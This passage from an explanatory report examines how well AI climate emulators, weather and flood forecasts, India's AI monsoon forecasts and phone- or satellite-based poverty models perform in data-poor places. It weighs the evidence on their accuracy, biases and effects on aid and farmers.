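Another remedy is to produce the missing data with a physics-based model. ACE2-SOM, an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on simulations from one such model, SHiELD, with CO2 at one, two and four times its 1997 level. It then accurately reproduced SHiELD's climate at three times that level, which was not in its training data. It also performed reasonably well when CO2 rose by 2% a year for 70 years, from the 1997 level to four times that.

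ACE2-SOM failed when CO2 quadrupled suddenly, which is the case in the third row of the invented example. In SHiELD, the lower atmosphere warms gradually because the ocean takes years to heat up. ACE2-SOM moved the atmosphere almost at once towards the state it would have over a fully warmed ocean, creating energy from nothing, and global rainfall dropped about ten times too sharply. In all of its training data, high CO2 had come with a warm ocean.

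Clark and colleagues broke this link with physically unrealistic simulations. In nine five-year runs of SHiELD, they warmed the sea by 1°C a year while changing CO2 at random every 30 days, between a quarter of a central level and four times that level. They added these runs to simulations of the historical climate and of the three CO2 levels, and trained a new emulator on a total of 90 simulated years, fewer than either of its predecessors needed.

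The new emulator passed the tests that the earlier ones had failed. When the sea was 4°C warmer, its pattern of warming was typically within 0.22°C of SHiELD's, including over land. It also reproduced the slow response to a sudden quadrupling of CO2. Versions trained without the random runs did worse on both tests, even when Clark and colleagues forced them to conserve energy, so the variety of the training data mattered more than the energy constraint. This is the strongest evidence so far that an emulator can learn the separate effects of the ocean and CO2.

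Like any emulator, though, it inherits the errors of the original model, including any in SHiELD's estimate of how strongly the climate responds to CO2. It also has a simplified ocean and sea ice, and it doesn't take airborne particles, methane or changes in land use as inputs. Long runs can also go wrong. In one of four 1,000-year simulations, the stratosphere suddenly dried out in year 506, and the simulated world then warmed by 1.6°C in about eight years for no physical reason.

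### Hiding some of the inputs

Yermakov and colleagues tried to fix the missing trend without using simulated climates. At each training step, they hid up to 20 of the model's 44 inputs at random so that it could not depend too heavily on any one. They also had it predict how far each temperature was from the global average surface temperature, which makes general warming easier to represent.

Hiding inputs reduced the error in the 2015–2024 warming trend from −0.28°C to −0.18°C per decade. The remaining shortfall is still large. If it continued for fifty years, the model would miss 0.9°C of warming, although a ten-year trend is too uncertain to extrapolate with confidence. The model's estimates of total atmospheric moisture became less accurate over the same test period.

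This method needs no climate simulations, so the model doesn't inherit a physics-based model's estimate of future warming. It still inherits ERA5's faults, including uncertain long-term trends in some variables.

### What planners can use

The evidence supports using emulators to extend the output of a physics-based model, within the range of climates they were trained and tested on. Suppose an engineer needs to estimate the once-in-a-century daily rainfall in a world with three times the recent CO2. A 30-year simulation has about a one-in-four chance of containing such a day. Clark and colleagues' emulator simulates about 775 years a day on a single processor, so in four days it could produce 3,100 years, with about 31 such days. The engineer could split those years into many short runs to reduce the risk of a sudden drift.

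Before anyone relies on the result, the engineer needs to check it against longer SHiELD runs. Clark and colleagues found good agreement with SHiELD for rainfall on the wettest day in a thousand, but a once-in-a-century day is more than 36 times rarer. SHiELD may also be wrong. If its extreme rainfall rises by 5% per degree and the Earth's by 7%, then after 4°C of warming the true increase will be 31%, but all 3,100 years will show 22%. The engineer should therefore compare several physics-based models, or emulators of several, and leave room to enlarge the spillway. The results also need more local detail, because squares about 100 km wide smooth out the local cloudbursts that fill a small reservoir.

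Crop planning allows more room for error, because a seed agency can change its recommendations every few years. Emulators that reproduce the present climate well can help the agency estimate how often bad seasons might occur now. But it should not rely on emulators trained only on past weather to choose which varieties to breed for the 2050s, since some of them get even the direction of temperature change over land wrong.

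There is little evidence that AI can predict how a warmer climate will affect coasts. The AIMIP models don't simulate sea level or melting ice sheets, and the ocean emulators miss slow changes in the deep ocean, where warming makes seawater expand and raises sea level. A city deciding how high to build a sea wall still needs physics-based projections of the ocean and ice.

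## Does AI work where few measurements exist?

In many poor countries, even today's weather goes largely unmeasured. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, sets a minimum standard for the stations each country runs and the readings it shares. Markus Repnik of the Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF), a fund for weather stations in poor countries, notes that the standard has been mandatory since 2023. But in the least developed countries and small island states, only 9% of the required surface stations and 13% of the required upper-air stations report as they should, according to SOFF (2026). Across 39 fragile and conflict-affected states, seven surface stations report. WMO's *SOFF in Action* (2026) reports that nearly 90% of required observations are missing across 77 countries.

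Many weather stations in these countries are broken or report irregularly, and the density of surface stations in Africa is far below global standards, according to WMO's *Closing the gap in observations*. WMO reports that Burundi registered 77% more stations and Liberia 71% more after training sessions, but many African countries have a mix of manual and automatic equipment from different suppliers, which makes it hard to collect and send the readings.

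Forecasts are also worse in poor countries. *Global inequalities in weather forecasts* (Linsenmeier and Shrader, 2023) compared the average accuracy of temperature forecasts and found that a one-day forecast in a poor country can be less accurate than a seven-day forecast in a rich one. Forecasts have improved since 1985, but the gap has persisted. Poorer countries have fewer ground stations and weather balloons, and those they have report less often. Linsenmeier and Shrader think better infrastructure would help close the gap.

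Some of the gap in forecast accuracy between rich and poor countries would probably remain, because many poor countries are in the tropics, where forecasts are generally less accurate than at higher latitudes, according to Rethink Priorities' *Better weather forecasting*. Linsenmeier and Shrader studied physics-based forecasts, so their result provides a baseline for AI to beat but doesn't measure how well AI performs.

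### How an error can stay hidden

A reanalysis such as ERA5 starts from a physics-based model's estimate and corrects it with measurements. For a single temperature, the correction is

corrected value = model estimate + K × (measurement − model estimate)

where K is a weight between 0 and 1 that is larger when the measurement is more reliable than the model. Suppose the true temperature in two towns is 30°C, but the model estimates 34°C for both. The first town has an accurate thermometer, and K is 0.8. The corrected value there is 34 + 0.8 × (30 − 34) = 30.8°C. The second town has no thermometer, so its value stays at 34°C. In practice, satellites and distant stations usually provide some correction, but a weaker one.

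An AI model trained on this reanalysis will learn to predict 34°C for the second town. If researchers then score it against the same reanalysis, its error will be zero. A better model that predicted the true 30°C would appear to be 4°C wrong, so a weather service choosing between them would pick the worse one.

Mozaffari and colleagues give examples of such errors. In the Amazon, ERA5 uses a fixed map of land cover, so it misses the effects of deforestation and understates climate trends that ground stations have recorded. Reanalyses also show strong drying in the southern and central Amazon that is absent from observational records. Other researchers have found temperature errors in the Ethiopian highlands. Researchers could find these errors because somebody had taken measurements nearby. Similar errors in places without stations may be unknown.

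Scoring models by region is a partial remedy, and *SAFE* (2025) introduces a tool that does this by country, subregion and income. Such scores can show who benefits from a new model. Mozaffari and colleagues cite a comparison in which the European Centre's AI model, AIFS, outperformed the Centre's physics-based forecast by a wider margin in richer and more densely populated regions. Poorer regions can gain from such a model and still fall further behind. But if the regional scores use a reanalysis as the truth, the second town's forecast will still look perfect. Finding the error requires thermometer readings that were used in neither the training data nor the test data.

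### From missing data to bad decisions

In *Biased artificial intelligence needs human help to avoid harmful climate action*, Debnath and colleagues argue that these gaps can lead governments to adopt the wrong climate policies, because an AI system might underestimate some industries' emissions or predict a region's weather poorly. The communities missing from the data are often those most exposed to floods, fires and drought, so the mistakes would harm people who have the least protection.

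The argument has three steps, and the evidence gets weaker with each. WMO's counts show that the data are missing. The comparison of AIFS with the physics-based forecast suggests that AI improves forecasts less in poorer regions, though differences in climate may explain some of that. The third step, that governments make worse decisions as a result, is an inference. Debnath told SciDev.Net in *Data bias fuelling flawed AI climate predictions* (2023) that the gap "is hard to quantify accurately". He noted instead that most AI climate companies are in rich countries and said there were "high chances" that their models suited those countries best.

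To measure the harm, researchers would have to compare decisions made with and without an AI system in a place with few data. Debnath's argument is a good reason to check a model locally before using it, but it doesn't show that the model will fail the check. Obed Ogega of the African Academy of Sciences told SciDev.Net that it would take time to understand how accurate such tools are, and that the risk of misinformation is greater where observations are scarce.

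### Floods on rivers without gauges

Most of the world's rivers have no gauge to measure their flow. Google's flood model learns from rivers with gauges and predicts the flow of rivers without them. It uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes weather data day by day and keeps a running summary. The summary can represent conditions such as how wet the soil is, which affects how much rain from the next storm runs off into the river. The model forecasts daily flow up to seven days ahead.

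*AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (2023) tested the model by withholding some gauges during training and then predicting the flow there. In harder tests, the researchers withheld every gauge in a climate zone or on a continent. They compared the model with the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), a European system built on a physics-based river model. GloFAS also relies on transfer. It copies settings from gauged rivers to ungauged ones nearby or in a similar climate, according to *AIFL* (2026), a paper on a newer AI flood model.

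The comparison used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flood alarms that were right) with recall R (the share of floods that the system forecast):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a river floods 10 times and a system gives 12 alarms, of which 8 are right, its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.73. A perfect system has an F1 of 1. F1 gives false alarms and missed floods equal weight, so it isn't enough for choosing a town's system if a missed flood would kill people.

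On ungauged rivers, the AI's five-day-ahead forecasts were about as reliable as GloFAS's same-day estimates, or better. A town could therefore get equally reliable warnings several days earlier. The comparison gave GloFAS an advantage, because its scores included rivers and years that its developers had used to tune it. Retuning it for each test would have taken too much computing.

*Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) compared another LSTM with GloFAS version 4 and found similar scores on a measure of how well the predicted flow matches the whole record. The researchers had trained the LSTM to do well on a different measure, and the two systems used different inputs and gauges. The result is compatible with Google's, which concerns floods instead of ordinary days, but it shows that using an LSTM doesn't guarantee an advantage.

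Models can also be less accurate on new rivers. An earlier model in *ML framework for global river flood predictions based on the Caravan dataset* (2022) had a typical error of 2.13 mm of water per day on gauges within its dataset and 2.59 mm on gauges elsewhere, about 22% higher. Both figures come from rivers with gauges, and rivers that nobody has ever measured may differ from them in ways that tests on withheld gauges cannot reveal.

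### Testing monsoon forecasts against rain gauges

India's monsoon programme shows how a country can check AI models without relying on a reanalysis. The India Meteorological Department (IMD) has daily rainfall data going back to 1901, and Masiwal and colleagues used a version based on a fixed network of 1,380 stations. Compared with these gauges, the ERA5 reanalysis is too dry over northwestern India around monsoon onset and too wet over the southeast. Five of the six AI models in the study were trained on ERA5 rainfall. The sixth, NeuralGCM, was trained on satellite rainfall estimates, which have a similar but weaker bias.

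The monsoon sets in only once a year, and most of the models had trained on data up to about 2018, which left six recent onsets for testing. Masiwal and colleagues therefore also tested the models on 1965–1978, before most of their training data begin. Forecasts for those years may be less accurate because there were few satellite observations to start them from. In the main monsoon region, most models predicted onsets up to 15 days ahead with an error about two days smaller than that of the historical average date. At 16 to 30 days, most did no better than the historical average.

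Accuracy was only one of the reasons for choosing two models for the 2025 forecasts:

| Model | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS | Chosen | Accurate enough and practical to run each week |
| NeuralGCM | Chosen | Accurate enough and practical to run each week |
| GraphCast | Rejected | Too little skill several weeks ahead |
| FuXi | Rejected | In some years it forecast no onset at all |
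| FuXi-S2S | Rejected | The team couldn't run it on current data |
| GenCast | Rejected | Needed about 100 times more computing, so testing it on many past years was impractical |

Aitken and colleagues then combined the two models' rainfall forecasts with the updated historical odds of onset. Their statistical formula gave the AI forecasts more weight for the coming week and the historical odds more weight for the fourth. It also gave less weight to an AI forecast of five wet days early in the season, when a long dry spell was more likely to follow. One week ahead, the combined forecast's Brier score was about 15% better than that of the updated odds alone. The gain was smaller for forecasts further ahead, but it lasted for four weeks in tests on 2000–2024 and three weeks in tests on 1965–1978. The results for 2000–2024 may slightly overstate the gain, because the AI models had trained on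 many of those years.

### What happened in 2025

The monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May, eight days early, then stopped advancing on 29 May for more than two weeks. A farmer further north who sowed because of the early start could have lost the crop. Both AI models' forecasts from 20 May predicted the heavy early rain in the south and the long dry period that followed. The combined forecasts had a Brier score about 20% better than the fixed historical odds, partly because those odds did badly in such an unusual year.

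This was one season, in places where the task was easier than average because the team had left out areas where dry spells often follow the first rains or where the onset date varies a lot over short distances. The forecasts went to 28 grid squares, each about 200 km across, and in seven of them the local onset had already happened before the first message went out. Aitken and colleagues reasonably excluded late forecasts when they scored the model, but those forecasts could not help farmers decide when to sow.

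Afterwards, 31–52% of farmers surveyed in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar reported changing their planting decisions because of the forecasts, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (2026). They mostly changed how they prepared their land, when they sowed, and which crops and inputs they used. IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* adds that government call centres surveyed the farmers by telephone. Neither account mentions a comparison group. Farmers often change their plans as a season develops, and some may have told a government caller what they thought the government wanted to hear. The survey is encouraging by Aitken and colleagues' test of whether farmers change their decisions, but it contains no evidence about income.

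### Did farmers earn more?

The best evidence on financial effects comes from an earlier randomised trial of a different forecast, in 250 villages in Telangana. *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial. Some villages received a forecast of the monsoon's arrival from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research at least a month ahead, some received insurance and some neither. The forecast was for an average arrival date, which was bad news for about a third of farmers, who had expected the monsoon earlier, and good news for another third, who had expected it later.

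Harvests alone would have been a misleading measure of how much this forecast helped either group of farmers. Farmers who got bad news cultivated 22% less land and spent 30% less on fertiliser than similar farmers without the forecast. Their farm profits fell, but more of them ran other businesses, they halved their debts, and their net savings rose by over $560 each. Farmers who got good news planted 15% more land and produced 22% more, but their profits didn't change much on average.

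The $560 saving that the Siasat Daily attributed to AI forecasts in Telangana appears to come from this trial, which did not test the system used in 2025. The University of Chicago claims on its climate website that early forecasts "nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes". That is hard to reconcile with Burlig and colleagues' summary, which puts the extra savings of farmers who got bad news at a little over 10% of their total income. The trial is good evidence that farmers act on an accurate forecast and can benefit from it, but it is still unknown how much the 38 million recipients gained in 2025.

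In 2026 the IMD took over with its own sub-district forecasts, which combine AI with existing physics-based models. Their stated error is four days, according to Business Standard. In a separate forecast, the IMD expected the monsoon to reach Kerala, on the southern coast, by 26 May, but it arrived on 4 June. Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth (2026) cite this miss in *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* and argue that the room for error must be even larger for a single farm. That is plausible, but a miss in Kerala doesn't measure the accuracy of the sub-district forecasts, which the IMD updates every week. A better test would be to compare those forecasts with local rain gauges, as Masiwal and colleagues did for the earlier models.

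### When patterns transfer, and when they don't

Both programmes apply patterns from well-measured places or periods to others. This is most likely to work when the same physical process operates in both and the model has data on the factors that control it. Rain runs off steep, saturated ground faster than off flat, dry ground in any country, so measurements from a river in Europe can inform predictions for one in Africa.

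A dam breaks this link. Suppose, in an invented example, that without a dam a heavy storm would send 1,000 cubic metres of water per second past a town, which floods above 900. An upstream reservoir can hold back 600 when it is half-empty, reducing the flow to 400, but nothing when it is full. A model trained only on rivers without dams would predict 1,000 every time and raise many false alarms. If the two cases were equally common, a model trained on this river's records without the reservoir's level would predict the average, 700. It would never forecast a flood, although half of these storms cause one. More rainfall data wouldn't help, because it doesn't show how much water the operator has stored.

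Irrigation causes a similar problem, since farmers take water from rivers according to their crops, canals and local rules. The right response to a forecast depends even more on local conditions. Two villages may get the same rain, but one grows a crop that survives a dry spell and the other doesn't. A global weather model can forecast the rain for both, but the forecast doesn't show which village can risk sowing early.

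AI models of living things also transfer less well to new places than models of air and water. Researchers estimate how much carbon the world's land absorbs partly from towers that measure gas exchange above forests and fields. Mozaffari and colleagues note that these towers are concentrated in Europe and North America, and that AI models trained on their data risk having the same blind spots. A savanna may respond to drought differently from any landscape such a model was trained on.

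It is less clear whether India's method would work in East Africa, where farmers also depend on seasonal rains. Aitken and colleagues found that the combined forecast lost little accuracy when its statistical part used fewer years of rainfall records. But their test removed only past records and left India's current weather observations intact. In a country with few working weather stations, the AI models would start from a poorer estimate of the atmosphere, and forecasters would have fewer rain gauges to check the forecasts against.

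### New stations or new models?

A trained AI model is much cheaper for a country to adopt than a network of stations, and developers have published several that anyone can use. Closing the gap in measurements in the least developed countries and small island states would take more than 2,000 new or repaired stations, according to a SOFF document posted by Anne Stein and based on an assessment from January 2020. Each station also needs power, spare parts, a data link and trained staff for as long as it operates, and upper-air stations need a steady supply of balloons.

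An AI model can make better use of existing readings, but it can't find out today's air pressure in a country where nobody measures it. SOFF estimates that the additional stations would multiply the surface readings these countries share by 28 and their upper-air readings by 12. It also reports experiments in which forecasts became markedly less accurate without surface readings, and in which upper-air readings from the tropics were particularly valuable. SOFF raises money for stations, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but AI and physics-based forecasts both start from current conditions, and the additional readings would improve that starting point.

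WMO points out that a weather balloon launched in Bhutan can improve forecasts far beyond the country's borders. Bhutan would pay for all the balloons but get only part of the benefit, so it would have good reason to launch fewer than the world needs. This is a strong reason for richer countries to share the cost, including those whose companies build AI models on the data.

A weather service with little money can try AI before its network is complete. It can run a free model alongside its current forecast and compare both with the gauges it has, starting where the record is longest. It should also protect those gauges from budget cuts, because a new gauge would take a decade to record ten monsoon onsets for testing. Masiwal and colleagues could test AI models on the monsoons of 1965–1978 only because India was measuring its rain then.

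## Can AI decide who receives aid?

Household income is even harder to measure than rainfall. People who sell food from home or work only at harvest leave almost no record of their earnings, so a government that wants to pay the poorest has to estimate who they are, usually with a proxy means test based on housing and possessions. Satellite images and phone records can cover places that surveys do not, as Devpolicy Blog's *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (2026) explains.

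### How a poverty model is built

Interviewers ask a sample of households what they own or consume, and researchers turn the answers into poverty scores. They use these scores as labels to train a model that predicts poverty from data covering many more people, such as satellite images of their neighbourhoods or logs of their phone use. The model then estimates a score for everyone else, and the government pays the people with the lowest scores until it reaches a cutoff or runs out of money.

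The phone logs show when, where and with whom people communicate, but not what they say. For a trial in Bangladesh, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, 2025) converted each subscriber's log into 1,578 statistics, including how often the person called, how many people they contacted and how much they moved between phone masts.

Errors can enter at every step. The survey may be out of date. When the pandemic began, Togo's last census was from 2011 and had no data on household wealth. Satellite models of African wealth often learn from surveys that the US government's aid agency funded. In *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025) think new surveys are unlikely after the agency's budget cuts. Inputs may also be missing, because people without phones have no phone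 logs.

The labels can also measure the wrong thing. Many surveys count possessions, but a family whose harvest fails may go hungry long before it sells its television. The World Bank reports that models based on housing, assets and education miss such sudden losses whichever algorithm they use, because these characteristics barely change when a family's living standard drops.

Togo's labels had a related weakness. Aiken and colleagues could not measure consumption in a phone survey during the pandemic, so they trained the model on a proxy means score, which captured about 48% of the variation in consumption. They then checked the model against the same kind of score, so this check could not detect errors in the score itself.

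### What the Togo study compared

Togo's government wanted to pay people in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, but had only enough money for 29% of the people there. Satellite-based wealth estimates identified the cantons, and phone records ranked the subscribers within them. Aiken and colleagues calculated each method's exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29% that it would leave out. They used a 2020 phone survey of 8,915 people for the rural programme and a 2018–2019 in-person survey of 4,171 households for a hypothetical national programme. Only the in-person survey measured consumption.

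| Method | Poor people left out, rural programme | Poor people left out, imagined national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
| Index of possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question scorecard | No data | 40% |
| Proxy means test | No data | 37% |
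| Lottery | 70% | 71% |

The phone model reduced exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with targeting aid by area. The 4% comes from the national programme, although *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, attributes the whole range to the rural one. The phone model also left out 9–35% more poor people than methods that need a register of every household. Using it was reasonable in Togo, which had no time to build a register, but a government that already has a recent one should reject the model.

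Even where the phone model did best, it would have missed more than half of the poor. Among 1,000 people in the eligible cantons, 290 were poor, and the model would have found about 136 of them. Choosing the poorest cantons would have found 96, and a lottery about 84.

The national comparison makes both the phone model and the register look more accurate than they would be in practice. For the register, Aiken and colleagues assumed a perfectly calibrated proxy means test, though they note that real tests become less accurate with age. For the phone model, they could score only households with matching phone records, which excluded 2,000 of the 6,171 surveyed, mostly because those households gave no phone number. If the excluded households were as likely to be poor as the rest and the phone method could pay none of them, its exclusion error would be about 66% instead of 50%. Surveyors could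 still visit these households to assess them for the register.

### People the model never ranks

The model was only one of the reasons poor people in Togo missed out on aid. About 40% of eligible voters tried to register by phone, and 72% of those succeeded, after four attempts on average. The model then identified 47% of the poor. If these rates applied equally to poor people, then of every 100 poor voters, 40 tried to register, 29 succeeded and about 14 qualified for payment. A perfect model would have raised the number who qualified to 29. Registering everyone and keeping the same model would have raised it to 47, if there had been enough money to pay them.

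Men in rural Togo were also more likely than women to have a phone (71% compared with 33%). Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not systematically exclude women more than men, but that audit used the 4,171 households with phone records. Even if a model is fair to the women in its data, the programme can still miss most other women.

One remedy is to put households without phones at the top of the list, as *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) did when it tested phone-based selection in Afghanistan. This works best if not owning a phone is a good sign of poverty and officials can verify that a household has no phone. Without that check, people could move up the list by hiding their phones.

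### Surveys, neighbours or phones

In the 2023 trial in Bangladesh, researchers, the government and the charity GiveDirectly gave about $300 each to 22,000 households in the south of the country, aiming for the poorest 21%. The researchers measured consumption in about 5,000 households and used the results to test a model based on phone records against the two usual ways of identifying the poorest. One was a proxy means test based on 45 characteristics, and the other was a set of meetings in 180 neighbourhoods where 12–25 residents chose the poorest households together.

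The proxy means test found 52% of the poorest households and the phone model found 32%, according to Devpolicy Blog, so their exclusion errors were 48% and 68%. This 20-percentage-point gap is probably what the World Bank meant when it put the model's error rate about 20% higher. Both methods used machine learning, so the test's advantage came from its data. Household assets and size predicted consumption better than phone calls did.

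The neighbourhood meetings were less accurate than the phone model, but they chose widows and widowers more often. In the study, choosing a widow counts as an error if her consumption is above the cutoff, even if her neighbours know that she is ill or depends on gifts. The best method therefore depends partly on whether a programme aims to help people with low consumption or people their community considers needy.

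The choice between a survey and phone analysis also depends on cost. Suppose a government must screen a million households, at $5 each for a survey or 10 cents each for phone analysis, and that 52% of the payments reach the poorest with the survey and 32% with phone analysis. On a budget of $10 million, the survey leaves $5 million for payments, of which $2.6 million reaches the poorest. Phone analysis leaves $9.9 million, of which $3.2 million reaches them. On a budget of $100 million, the survey gets $49.4 million to the poorest and phone analysis $32 million. With these invented costs, the survey becomes the better choice above about $13 million.

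Aiken and colleagues use real costs and budgets to estimate that phone-based selection would do the most good in up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, mainly those with little money for each household they screen. The estimate uses data from a single point in time, so it does not account for models becoming less accurate.

### Accuracy that fades

Phone models such as Togo's lose accuracy as they age, and a study in Haiti suggests that retraining may not always restore it. *Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) followed 505 phone users surveyed in 2018 and 2021. Predictions from a model trained on the first survey had a correlation of 0.44 with users' wealth at the time. When the same model was given phone records from two years later, the correlation with their new wealth was 0.37.

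According to the paper's summary, a model trained on the newer survey did better, but the paper's results show that it did worse, with a correlation of 0.32 rather than 0.37. With so few people, the difference could be chance. Even so, the phone records may have become less informative. Apps such as WhatsApp hide calls and messages from the phone company, and the pandemic changed people's routines. Some households had also become richer or poorer relative to others. Retraining the model on a new survey can account for new habits, but it can't recover calls that the phone company no longer sees.

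Wealthier and better-educated people were also more likely to remain in the Haitian sample of phone data over time, partly because they keep the same number for longer. An agency that checks its model only on people it can still reach may therefore miss errors among the poorest.

People may also change their behaviour when money depends on a score. After Indonesia introduced cash transfers in 2008 and 2013, formal employment fell by around 8% in the first year, according to research described on Devpolicy Blog. Recipients may have feared that a registered job would cost them future payments. Nobody knows yet whether complex models make this better or worse. People can't easily adapt to a formula they don't understand, but they may turn down opportunities because they can't tell which ones count against them.

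### Why the poorest places look less poor

Even a newly trained satellite model tends to overestimate the wealth of the poorest places. Suppose two villages have the same roofs, roads and fields, but one scores 10 on a wealth scale from 0 to 100 and the other scores 30. The model can't distinguish them, so the estimate with the smallest squared error is 20 for both, which is 10 points too high for the poorer village and 10 points too low for the richer one.

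The same compromise affects every place that a model can't fully distinguish from others, so its estimates shrink towards the average. In tests on African survey data, Pettersson and colleagues found that their satellite estimates rose by only 0.79 points for each additional point of true wealth. If average wealth is 32, the typical estimate is

estimate = 32 + 0.79 × (true wealth − 32)

| True wealth | Typical estimate |
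|---|---|
| 10 | 14.6 |
| 18 | 20.9 |
| 32 | 32.0 |
| 60 | 54.1 |

A programme that pays every village below 20 would wrongly exclude the one at 18. If it paid the poorest quarter of villages instead, this kind of shrinkage would do no harm, because it doesn't change their ranking. But the programme still couldn't tell which of the two identical-looking villages needed help. Shrinkage also distorts evaluations of aid. If a project raised wealth by 5 points, the satellite estimates would show a rise of only about 4.

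The simplest correction reverses the formula, which turns 14.6 back into 10. But it also magnifies the model's random errors by about 27%, because it divides them by 0.79. Another method, Tweedie's correction, adjusts each estimate using the distribution of all the estimates. When Pettersson and colleagues averaged wealth over districts, this correction raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90, where 1 means no shrinkage, and reduced the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points.

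Developers can also train the model with a penalty on the largest average error in any fifth of the wealth distribution. This reduced shrinkage, raising the slope from 0.79 to 0.99, but made errors larger overall. The model explained 67–70% of the variation in wealth, down from 74–76%.

These corrections work best for averages over many places. They can't separate the two villages, because the villages look the same in the images. Pettersson and colleagues warn users not to treat the corrected estimates as free of bias.

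### Cities, villages and the national score

A satellite map can explain most of the variation in wealth across a country and still be poor at comparing one village with another. Suppose half of a country's neighbourhoods are rural, with an average wealth of 20, and half are urban, with an average of 50. Within each group, wealth has a standard deviation of 10. A model that can only tell urban places from rural ones would explain 69% of the national variation (15² / (15² + 10²)), but none of the variation among villages or among city neighbourhoods.

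Real models do better than this, but they have the same weakness. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) found that such maps are worse at distinguishing levels of wealth within urban or rural areas than across a whole country. It also examines whether the maps overestimate wealth in cities relative to the countryside, or the reverse. Either bias could shift aid between cities and the countryside, and officials who regard the map as objective may not question it.

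The area each image covers probably contributes. In *Beyond Point Predictions*, Pettersson and colleagues used images of squares about 6.7 km wide. A slum and a rich district one kilometre apart would share most of an image, so the model has little information to tell them apart.

Phone data can distinguish between neighbours, but its accuracy varies by place too. In Haiti, the rank correlation between estimated and actual wealth was 0.37 among 1,005 urban users and 0.04 among 124 rural ones. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) found that the accuracy of Togo's phone model also differed between regions. A government should therefore test a model in the places where the government will pay people, and check that the model can detect the differences that will decide who gets the money.

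Sending surveyors to places where the satellite model's predictions are uncertain can reduce these errors. Pettersson and colleagues simulated this for 17 African countries, using models trained only on data from other countries. For any permitted exclusion rate up to 30%, this approach delivered more aid per eligible recipient on average than either surveying every neighbourhood or paying every neighbourhood. But they set the total budget equal to the cost of surveying the whole country, so a full survey would have left nothing for aid. With cheaper surveys or a larger budget, the advantage would be smaller. The method also needs a recent local survey to set its error limits, and it selects neighbourhoods, not the poor families within them.

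### Jordan's choice of indicators

More accurate predictions do not help if a programme measures need badly. Jordan's Takaful programme gave monthly payments of 40 to 136 dinars ($56 to $192) to 120,000 households in 2022, with financing from the World Bank. The National Aid Fund, which runs the programme, removes families that fail its basic criteria and ranks the rest with a formula that combines 57 indicators. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) argues that several of these indicators misrepresent poverty.

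A car can lower a family's priority for aid, although some poor families need one for work or to fetch water. One woman in a poor southern village said her family used its car to carry water but sometimes couldn't afford fuel. The programme dropped the family in 2022, and she blamed the car. High water and electricity use may also count against a household, although large families and those caring for a sick relative may need more of both.

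The formula counts only Jordanian citizens when it calculates household size. Jordanian women can't pass on their citizenship as men can, so a woman who has four children with a foreign husband would count as a household of one. More data about her income wouldn't correct this, because the error is in how the formula counts household members.

Another rule distorts the data that applicants provide. Several applicants told Human Rights Watch that they could apply only if their declared income matched their expenses. The National Aid Fund said that expenses could exceed income by about 20%. Under that limit, a coffee-shop worker who earned 250 dinars a month could declare expenses of up to 300. He spent at least 320, sometimes with help from relatives, so he lowered the expenses on his form. Applicants who instead declare a higher income may also harm their chances, because the formula uses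 declared income whenever it exceeds the formula's own estimate.

The Fund replied that the indicators measure several dimensions of poverty and that no single indicator would exclude a household. But it acknowledged that owning a car less than five years old, or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars, automatically excludes a household. It said it had limited declared expenses because many applicants reported high spending and no income. The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective poverty programmes, and said it was helping the Fund refine the formula.

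Human Rights Watch based its findings on 70 interviews, which can reveal faulty rules but not how many poor families those rules exclude. Outsiders can't easily estimate that number either, because the Fund would not publish the full list of indicators or their weights.

### Recent decisions in other countries

Systems that check official records can make similar mistakes without predicting anything. South Africa's relief grant used automated bank and database checks to confirm that applicants had no income. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. allAfrica's *Governments Shouldn't Rely On AI to Decide Who Gets a Social Grant* attributes this drop to the new application process. Some of the people removed may not have qualified, but a bank deposit can be a loan or a gift rather than income. In January 2025 the High Court declared the rules that authorised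 these checks unconstitutional, and the government has appealed.

Indonesia shows why official lists can be poor training data. In September 2025, local media reported that 45% of social assistance recipients might have been the wrong people, and the government removed 1.9 million recipients. Many of those removed protested that they were victims of system errors. *Who gets help and why*, published on Devpolicy Blog, describes fieldwork which found that survey staff took shortcuts when short of time and that some respondents hid their possessions. A model trained on such records would learn the resulting errors.

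Kazakhstan is using AI for more of its aid payments. Since August 2026 AI has helped to assign one-off local payments, and the government planned to start selecting people by need in October, according to Kazinform's *Получателей госпомощи в Казахстане начнут определять с помощью ИИ*. The system proposes recipients and a local authority makes the final decision. A related database combines more than 30 government sources on 6.2 million households. Profit.kz's *Искусственный интеллект и новые алгоритмы меняют правила назначения соцвыплат в Казахстане* reports that officials also check families' living conditions, particularly when the system classifies a family as well-off. These checks could catch wrongful exclusions that a database alone would miss, but neither report gives an error rate.

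### Whether to select at all

Human Rights Watch wants Jordan and the World Bank to stop ranking families by poverty and instead pay everyone in broad groups, such as children, disabled people and the elderly. It cites an estimate that a modest package of these payments would cost Jordan less than 1% of national income in its first year and slightly over 2% by 2035. The government would still need records of age and disability, but it would not need a model of each family's wealth.

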